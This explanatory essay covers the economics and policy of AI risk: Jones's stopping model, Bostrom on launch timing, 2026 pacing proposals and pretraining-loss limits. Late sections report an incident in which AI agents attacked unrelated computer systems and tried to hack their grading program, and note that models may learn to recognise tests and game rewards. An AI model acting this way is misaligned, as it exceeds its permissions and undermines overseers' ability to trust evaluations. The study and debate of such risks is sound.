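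The most common of the three severe problems, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in only 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. The assistant sometimes wrote complete romantic messages. Users seem to have sent these unchanged, and a few later regretted it.

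Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the kind of user who submits ratings may have changed. Users also rated these cases more favorably than the average conversation. This fits the claim that markets can reward AI for weakening people's judgment, although some users may want to defer to a machine.

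The ratings are fairly rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's scores were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" from one and a "severe" from the other would count as agreement. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their results concern what happens to a person in a single conversation, and a country could stop depending on its citizens even if very few such conversations took place, or remain a healthy democracy even if many did.

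## Precaution and the best speed for a risky technology

Nobody can yet measure how likely AI is to ruin civilization, but governments and companies still have to decide how fast to develop it. Some writers want developers to show that a risky technology is safe before anyone uses it. Economists more often weigh the expected gains against the risk and calculate when to stop, how quickly to adopt the technology, or how long to wait. Their answers differ widely because they make different assumptions about where the risk comes from and whose lives count.

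### Weak and strong precaution

The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains the best-known weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, is a stronger version. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and it requires whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe.

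The weak version of the precautionary principle removes one excuse for doing nothing but does not require anyone to act, so a government could accept it and still restrict almost nothing. The strong version could block almost any technology. For example, an AI company would have to show that its models could not contribute to a disaster, and nobody can show that for a technology whose uses people have not yet invented. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel reports that critics often call the principle either vacuous or irrational for these reasons.

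The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of those critics, proposed a narrower rule for catastrophes, under which regulators should take special precautions against the worst outcomes even when they cannot say how likely those outcomes are. He argued that people often underestimate the expected loss from an unlikely catastrophe, and that politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. If regulators have no usable probabilities at all, he thinks it may be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin, unless doing so would sacrifice a great deal.

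Maximin clearly rules out making mirror bacteria, because the worst result of making them is mass extinction, while the worst result of not making them is that some drugs remain expensive. Maximin is much less helpful for AI, because people can also imagine extinction if we give up AI, for example from a pandemic that better technology would have stopped.

### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a strict version of the principle but apply it only to irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system. They compare such harm to the ruin of a gambler who loses his whole fortune and can't keep playing. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for other risks.

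Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin. If taking that chance once seems reasonable, the same reasoning would justify taking it again. After 10,000 such actions, the chance of survival is 37 per cent. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

They add a second argument that does not depend on repetition. If ruin lasts forever, its harm is infinite, and so is the expected harm, however small the probability. The gains from a technology are finite, so they can never outweigh that expected harm.

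The argument from repetition is sound as long as people keep taking risks of about the same size. But as with the fragile world hypothesis, the total risk can stay low if the individual risks shrink fast enough. Whether a society can make its technology safer that quickly is an empirical question.

The argument from infinite harm counts against every option, including doing nothing. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. Unless that chance is exactly zero, doing nothing also has an infinite expected harm, so a 1 in 870,000 chance of ruin comes out as bad as an even chance. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating natural risks as practically zero, because life has survived them for three billion years. That record is good evidence that natural risks are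 small, and no new technology has a similar record. But this is a reason to compare probabilities, which the infinite harm was supposed to make unnecessary.

People who care only about avoiding ruin could choose the option with the lowest total probability of ruin. They would still have to find out whether that means developing a technology slowly, quickly or never.

The strict principle also depends on judging correctly which harms can spread. Taleb and colleagues would severely limit genetically modified crops because they think the harm could become global. They consider the dangers of nuclear power comparatively limited and better understood. Many biologists would disagree with them about the crops.

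### When stopping is dangerous too

Sunstein objects to strong precaution mainly because precautions have risks of their own. In *Precautions & nature* he calls the principle incoherent because "it condemns the very steps that it requires". He argues in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that the principle forbids every course of action, including inaction, and so gives no guidance.

An official who would approve only what is almost certainly safe could approve neither the development of superintelligence nor a permanent worldwide ban on it. States might fight over enforcing the ban, or the enforcers might become a lasting tyranny. Even a successful ban on all new technology would produce the permanent stagnation that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

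Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* summarises the three parts of Steel's reply. The first is a rule that decision-makers should avoid any procedure that scientific uncertainty could paralyse. Steel thinks relying only on cost-benefit analysis breaks this rule, because nobody may act until the expected benefits of a precaution are shown to exceed its costs. The second is a "tripod", which links a type of harm and a standard of evidence to a recommended precaution. For example, officials might restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could cause a catastrophe.

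The third part, proportionality, is his answer to Sunstein. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the harm and standard of evidence used to justify it must not also count against it. It should also be efficient, meaning that officials should choose the least costly consistent precaution.

If a permanent ban could plausibly lead to catastrophe, the official could not consistently support it on precautionary grounds. She could then consider milder measures, such as a two-year delay with inspections, and adopt the least burdensome one that posed no comparable danger. If none existed, she could raise the standard of evidence, for instance by requiring experimental support for the mechanism, and apply the new standard to both development and the ban.

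This makes the principle coherent, but it shifts the dispute to which dangers are plausible. People who fear AI will find the path from superintelligence to extinction plausible and the path from a ban to tyranny far-fetched, and their opponents will think the reverse. Proportionality requires each side to judge both paths by the same standard, but it can't establish how probable either one is, or what to do when both are plausible and one is ten times more likely.

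### Jones's stopping rule

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long people should run an AI that makes them much richer but might kill everyone. In his simple model, the AI raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and has a probability δ of ending the world in each year of use. After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δ*T*). If people survive, they keep that level of consumption forever.

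Let *u*(*c*) be the satisfaction, or utility, that a person gets from consumption *c*, with death counted as zero. The best *T* makes the survival chance multiplied by *u*(*c*) as large as possible. One more year of AI adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. It also puts everything at risk, for an expected loss of δ × *u*(*c*). People should stop when the two are equal, which gives

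δ × *v*(*c*) = *g*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)).

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year each, so *v* is now roughly 6.

If growth is 10 per cent and the annual risk is 1 per cent, people should stop when *v* reaches 10. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and *v* rises by 0.1 for every year of 10 per cent growth. It therefore takes 40 years to go from 6 to 10. By then people would be 55 times richer, but the chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. Under this model, people should therefore accept a one in three chance of extinction.

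A small change in the risk reverses the advice. At 2 per cent a year, the expected loss is 2 per cent of 6 years of consumption, or 12 per cent of a year's consumption. That exceeds the 10 per cent gain, so people should never start. Jones says both risk figures are completely made up, and nobody knows the true figure to within a factor of two. The model therefore can't settle whether to build AI, but it does show how much the decision depends on the risk.

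The result changes just as much if the value of extra wealth falls faster. Economists measure this with a parameter γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher when utility flattens faster. If γ is 2 and present consumption counts as 1, utility is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so no amount of wealth could make life more than one sixth better. The value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption has grown by 57 per cent and the total extinction risk is 4 per cent. If γ is 3, people should stop after 2.4 years.

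Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk when people first use the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may also halve. The table shows the largest extinction risk that would be worth taking.

| Value of γ | 10 per cent growth | 10 per cent growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
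|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 per cent | 57 per cent | 93 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 2 | 4.9 per cent | 29 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 3 | 1.9 per cent | 26.5 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 26.9 per cent |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters far more than becoming infinitely rich. Additional consumption adds less and less to a life, while additional years of life are the same kind of good as the years extinction would take. Using the model to defend a large gamble therefore depends mainly on AI extending life, rather than on growth.

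Both models treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, since each person faces the same danger either way. Parfit would have disagreed, because he thought the loss of the last survivors was by far the worst part of a catastrophe. Jones acknowledges that people who share that instinct would accept less risk.

Giving more weight to the future can make Jones's model either more or less cautious. In one example with infinite consumption and γ at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if the death rate stays the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves the death rate. The 91 per cent figure depends on an unchanged birth rate, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example where a fixed number of people are born each year and live twice as long, Jones gets a limit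 of 50 per cent.

His calculations leave out the possibility of making AI safer first. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of pausing. After he corrected a coding error in August 2025, his results showed that pausing would be best under some assumptions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised 2026) concludes that the world is doing too little on AI safety, given the risk.

### Adopting slowly while learning

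A society can adopt a technology in some industries before others. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which industries can adopt a new technology one after another while society learns how much harm it does. They find that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up over time.

A simplified example shows why it can be better to wait. Suppose an industry gains 1 unit in the first year from adopting a new technology. There is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is harmful, and everyone will know by the end of the year. If the technology is harmful, an industry that has already adopted it cannot switch back and loses 10 units. Adopting at once brings a gain of 1 and an expected loss of 2, so waiting is better. If half the adopters could switch back without loss, the expected loss would be only 1, and waiting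 would no longer help.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason for slower adoption. In the example, a technology twice as powerful would bring a gain of 2 and an expected loss of 4, so the benefit of waiting would double from 1 to 2.

The right speed also differs between industries. If the possible loss in one industry is only 3 units, the expected loss is 0.6, and that industry should adopt the technology immediately. A single tax on the technology would slow companies that ignore the harm they do to others, but it usually can't produce the best speed in every industry. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the preferred policy as a tax on machine learning plus restrictions in particular sectors.

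This is a good argument for being slow to put AI in charge of hospitals or power grids, where early failures would be harmful but survivable. It works much less well for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Joshua Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that making innovators pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand, but nobody could be held liable after extinction. If a technology could cause ruin without warning, people would have to learn about the danger from tests and smaller accidents, which may not resemble it.

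### Why faster growth could be safer

In Jones's simple model, speed makes no difference to the total risk. If an AI doubled both the growth rate and the annual risk, people would stop using it at the same level of consumption but in half the time, so the total risk would be the same. In effect, each advance carries a risk, as does each ball drawn from Bostrom's urn.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a different kind of risk, which depends on the technology people already have. For example, as long as states have nuclear weapons and no reliable defence, every year brings some chance of a nuclear war. Staying at that level of technology is dangerous, and inventing a defence sooner would reduce the total risk. They point out that returning the world to the technology of 1924 might lower the risk for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

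The table compares this with two other assumptions in a hypothetical case. People need ten major advances to reach safety and normally make one every ten years. In the first column, they face a risk of 0.5 per cent a year until they reach safety. In the second, each advance carries a 5 per cent risk at any speed. In the third, each advance carries a 5 per cent risk at the normal speed, but rushing makes people careless, so the risk per advance is proportional to the speed.

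| Policy | Risk per year | Risk per advance | Risk per advance, worse with haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half speed | 63 per cent | 40 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Normal speed | 39 per cent | 40 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Double speed | 22 per cent | 40 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Stop after five advances | 99 per cent within 1,000 years | 23 per cent | 23 per cent |

The same policy can be the safest or the most dangerous, depending on the column. Nuclear arsenals fit the first column fairly well. Launching the first superintelligence fits the other columns better, and the third fits best if companies cut safety tests to beat one another. A government that speeds up all research to shorten the period of nuclear danger may also speed up the race to superintelligence.

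Trammell and Aschenbrenner add an economic reason for speed, which is that richer people will give up more consumption for safety because they have less use for extra consumption and more to lose. If governments act on this, the annual risk first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In one simulation, the risk is now about 0.1 per cent a year and begins to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which is a small gain if the assumptions are very uncertain.

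This mechanism works only if γ is greater than 1. With logarithmic utility, people never become willing to sacrifice enough, and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. So the rapid flattening of utility that makes Jones's planner stop AI early also lets Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner survive.

Their result also depends on people speeding up protective technologies along with dangerous ones, and on governments using the new wealth well. They give a counterexample in which safety improves at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. Suppose better institutions cut the danger from any given technology to a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. If technology grows with the square root of time, the annual risk falls fast enough that humanity could survive forever. If it grows with time to the power 1.5, the annual risk falls too slowly and catastrophe becomes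 certain. Nielsen's fear that AI will advance faster than government resembles this case.

Critics doubt that wealth increases safety so reliably. According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad objected that an earlier version of the model made consumption the source of risk, whereas new technology plausibly drives the worst dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model answers this. An objection from an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* is harder to answer. It holds that states may pay for dangerous weapons however rich they are, because they fear being conquered. If so, growth could increase their arms spending as easily as their spending on safety.

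The 2024 paper suggests that even people who care only about survival "should often cheer technological advances". This is compatible with regulating how people use them, since wealth lowers risk in the model largely by making governments stricter. In the summary of a December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more guarded, describing a growth rate that minimises total risk, which is typically positive and may be high. Growing faster makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they have to choose between wealth and safety.

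### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people alive now, leaving the interests of future generations for separate analysis. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive will die within a few decades unless medicine improves enormously.

His first calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This means *x* must be below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence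 added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

People could also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent of its remaining value each year. The best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 per cent. At that point another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2 per cent of the original population, who could otherwise have had very long lives, would die that year.

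| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Starting risk of 20 per cent | Starting risk of 50 per cent | Starting risk of 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10 per cent | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50 per cent | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

An early launch can be best when progress is slow, because waiting achieves little, and also when progress is fast, because the work is soon finished. Caring less about the distant future than the near future usually lengthens the wait, since it reduces the value of the extra centuries. If the starting risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, a discount rate of 3 per cent a year changes the advice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

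Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore tends to favour developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers could also use test results to decide when to launch. In one scenario where nobody knows the starting risk, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent and adds about 18 months to the wait. He warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for instance by moving the work into secret military programmes. His advice assumes that whoever has a finished superintelligence will be willing to leave it unused, which is doubtful if a rival is close behind.

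Excluding future people makes the best wait much shorter. Suppose, in the case with a wait of 9.4 years, that the lives of future generations are worth as much in total as the long lives that people alive today could gain. The best wait rises to about 17 years, because existing people die during a delay, while future generations lose very little from it. Someone who cared only about future generations would wait forever if nothing else threatened humanity, since another year of research would always help. With a 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction from other causes, they would launch after about 38 years. These figures assume that safety research keeps succeeding at the same rate for decades.

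In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic said that Bostrom's starting point should obviously not guide society's decisions. The reply was that governments usually have an even narrower outlook and care little about people in other countries or in future millennia. Many governments do have this outlook, but that does not justify it. Another participant pointed out that existing people want more than long and healthy lives. Many also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, which a calculation that counts only their own years of life leaves out.

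The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick would gain from an earlier launch of superintelligence than the young and healthy would. Häggström is 58, so he belongs to a group that should favour an earlier launch by this reasoning, since older people have less time to wait. A surgeon can let each patient decide whether to have an operation, but launching superintelligence would expose everyone to the same risk, including people who would have refused.

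## Proposals to slow general AI capability

Bostrom would build superintelligence quickly and pause before launching it. In 2026, senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI proposed an earlier slowdown, which they call pacing. It would deliberately slow the growth of general AI capability so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

Most rules for AI concern what people do with it. A law might, for example, bar employers from letting a model reject job applicants, or bar anyone from using one to write malicious software. A pacing rule would instead limit how capable a model could become, whatever its owner wanted it for. Such a rule would also hold back useful work such as medical research, so it makes sense only if much of the danger comes from general capability rather than from a few applications that governments could block separately. Anyone who supports it treats AI as dangerous by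 default, at least at the present speed of development.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no leading company did so.

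Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used it well. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any serious way. He compares studying their alignment problems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

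Amodei's objection is about technical research, but legislators and the public also need time, and they could have used it in 2023. He himself gives public deliberation as a reason for slowing down now.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, which he says is mainly because AI systems do more of the work of building the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions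 of dollars of damage. That forecast extrapolates a long way from a minor incident, although he says similar, less severe ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also called for a slowdown. Constantin (2026) reported on 6 September, in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, that Pachocki thought no laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed. On the day of his appeal, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday.

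### Amodei's plans and the White House Accord

Amodei's September plan has three steps. In the first, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with about the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work among a bank's staff in this way. Anthropic adopted this step without waiting for other companies.

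In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as each side could verify the other's compliance. Amodei mainly has China in mind, and in his November essay he says the United States should seek its cooperation without loosening export controls.

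Embedded evaluators would help with pacing mainly because they could tell outsiders whether a company was keeping to a limit. They would not slow development by themselves, but without them a company could announce a slowdown and carry on as before.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, followed on 29 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the laboratories agreed in the Accord to establish safety standards and best practices. According to Amodei, it also advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. But because the agreement is voluntary, a company can leave whenever compliance becomes too expensive.

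In November Amodei outlined possible legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development completely, and would slow the growth of the most advanced capabilities in general. He still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first.

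In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would carry out the whole cycle of designing, training and testing a better AI, which would then do the same. A speed limit would restrict how fast this cycle could run, so that people could examine each generation before it built the next.

Suppose a company needs 12 months to build its next generation of AI, and each generation shortens the time needed for its successor by a quarter. The intervals would be 12 months, then 9, then 6.75, and so on, and would never total more than 48 months, however many generations there were. Shortages of chips or electricity would slow this down long before the intervals reached zero, but most of the generations would still arrive close together at the end. If a law required at least six months between generations, the company would complete six in those four years, and inspectors would have at least six months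 to study each one.

Inspectors could count model generations only if everyone agreed on what a new generation was. A company could release ten small improvements and call none of them a new model, so a limit on generations needs some measure of capability.

### How to calculate pretraining loss

Pachocki's preferred measure is pretraining loss. Developers usually build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In the second, developers use methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to teach it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model, before the second stage, predicts text that was not in its training data, so a lower loss is better.

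The model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, find its natural logarithm and reverse the sign, then average the results over the whole text. For *N* predictions with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the loss is

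*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Perplexity is e^*L*, where *L* is the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after "I", the model gives "really" a probability of 0.5, then gives "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.8. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3, or 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

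Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that training a better predictor is the same as training a better compressor. If a model predicts a text well, a computer can store that text in less space by giving short codes to the likely tokens. He believes that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from this process, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. If so, one number could measure much of the progress that dozens of tests now measure separately.

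The number can still mislead, because it depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. For example, suppose two models repeatedly choose between two tokens. One always gives the right token a probability of 60 per cent, so its first choice is always correct, and its loss is 0.51. The other gives the right token a probability of 99 per cent nine times out of ten and 1 per cent the tenth time. It is wrong a tenth of the time but has a lower loss, 0.47.

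### OpenAI's figures and the proposal for common limits

On 22 November Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures for its models from GPT-3.5 onward, GPT-3.5 being the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. He accepted that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives approximate figures of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model.

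| | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37 per cent |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40 per cent |
| Unnamed model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47 per cent |
| Range in which Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | about 50 per cent |

The last column is e^(−*L*), the geometric mean of the probabilities. The differences look small, but Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of breakthroughs in AI training methods could begin as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

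He expects "further transformative capabilities" as loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects today's methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable, and models to become better at recognising when they are being tested. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the resulting proposal, under which developers would commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not go past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet some concrete milestone, and would then set another limit.

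Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the proposal, replied to Davidmanheim's post that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that people are unlikely to find a way soon. If he is right, companies that took the milestone seriously might stay at the first limit for many years, or they might accept a much weaker achievement under commercial pressure.

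Mowshowitz collected reactions to the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This unpredictability is the best argument for a general limit, since governments cannot ban a dangerous application that nobody has foreseen. But it also means that nobody can show that a loss of 0.70 is the right place to stop. The dangerous ability might appear at 0.74, or not until 0.60.

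### How fast loss is falling

Two days after OpenAI released its figures, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the figures. From 2022 until early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. A company with a model at 0.76 would take about 2.7 years to reach 0.70 at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later rate.

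METR discusses how to interpret the change and what further data would help. There is good reason for caution, because the figures cover just 13 models from one company, and only a few of them determine the later rate. OpenAI measured the loss on what it admits was a small sample of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. If OpenAI has trained its recent models on a larger share of code, they would predict code better without having improved as much at other things.

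Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this worry. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text. Models that did well on one kind of text usually did well on the others. OpenAI's unpublished training methods may differ from those used to train these models.

Even if the measurements are sound, OpenAI may simply have been catching up. As *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out, OpenAI was widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph, it finished a model that its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit. The loss would have fallen quickly for a while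 without any permanent change in the rate of progress.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, appears to be making rapid gains. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic released in December, describes a large drop in loss for an unreleased model from November. The model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, on a measure of overall capability. One model cannot establish a trend, but its gains are a little harder to explain by OpenAI's history. If loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, catching up will become a much less convincing explanation.

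### What a limit on loss would miss

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

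A limit based on loss is difficult to apply across laboratories because their figures are not on the same scale. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This lowers the loss per token, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to a limit based on the raw figures than they are.

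Suppose two companies' models each have a total loss of 104 on the same 100-word passage. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.52, but dividing by the number of words gives 1.04 for both. In reply to Davidmanheim's criticism, people at OpenAI said that this adjustment was easy and that they had not proposed a specific rule. All the companies would also have to use the same text, and it would have to be new or secret, because a model that had seen it in training would predict it too well.

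More seriously, pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
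| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss but differ by 15.5 points, and o3 is 22 points above GPT-4o. Lorica attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. A rule against letting loss fall below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the considerably more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

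OpenAI's record suggests that such a limit might have missed much of the company's progress. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, although it came out nearly three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining. If the signatories of the pause letter had persuaded OpenAI in 2023 to accept GPT-4's loss as a limit, a small margin of error would have allowed most of its later models.

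Ivanov estimated how much a limit might slow progress in general. He used a simple formula that takes a model's pretraining loss and release date and predicts its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. Progress without improvement in loss was therefore 52 per cent of the usual rate, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent.

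If these results apply to the leading companies, a fixed limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. An advance of 20 points would take about 2.9 years instead of 1.5. The delay could still be worthwhile, since pacing is meant to gain time. But Ivanov is unsure whether the results would hold under a real limit. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more money and researchers into other methods, and progress might then continue at more than half its former speed.

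Kaplan thinks this shift might itself be dangerous. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get a high score in ways its developers did not intend. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the agents tried to hack the program that graded them. Governments that restrict pretraining could push companies towards the kind of training that worries safety researchers most.

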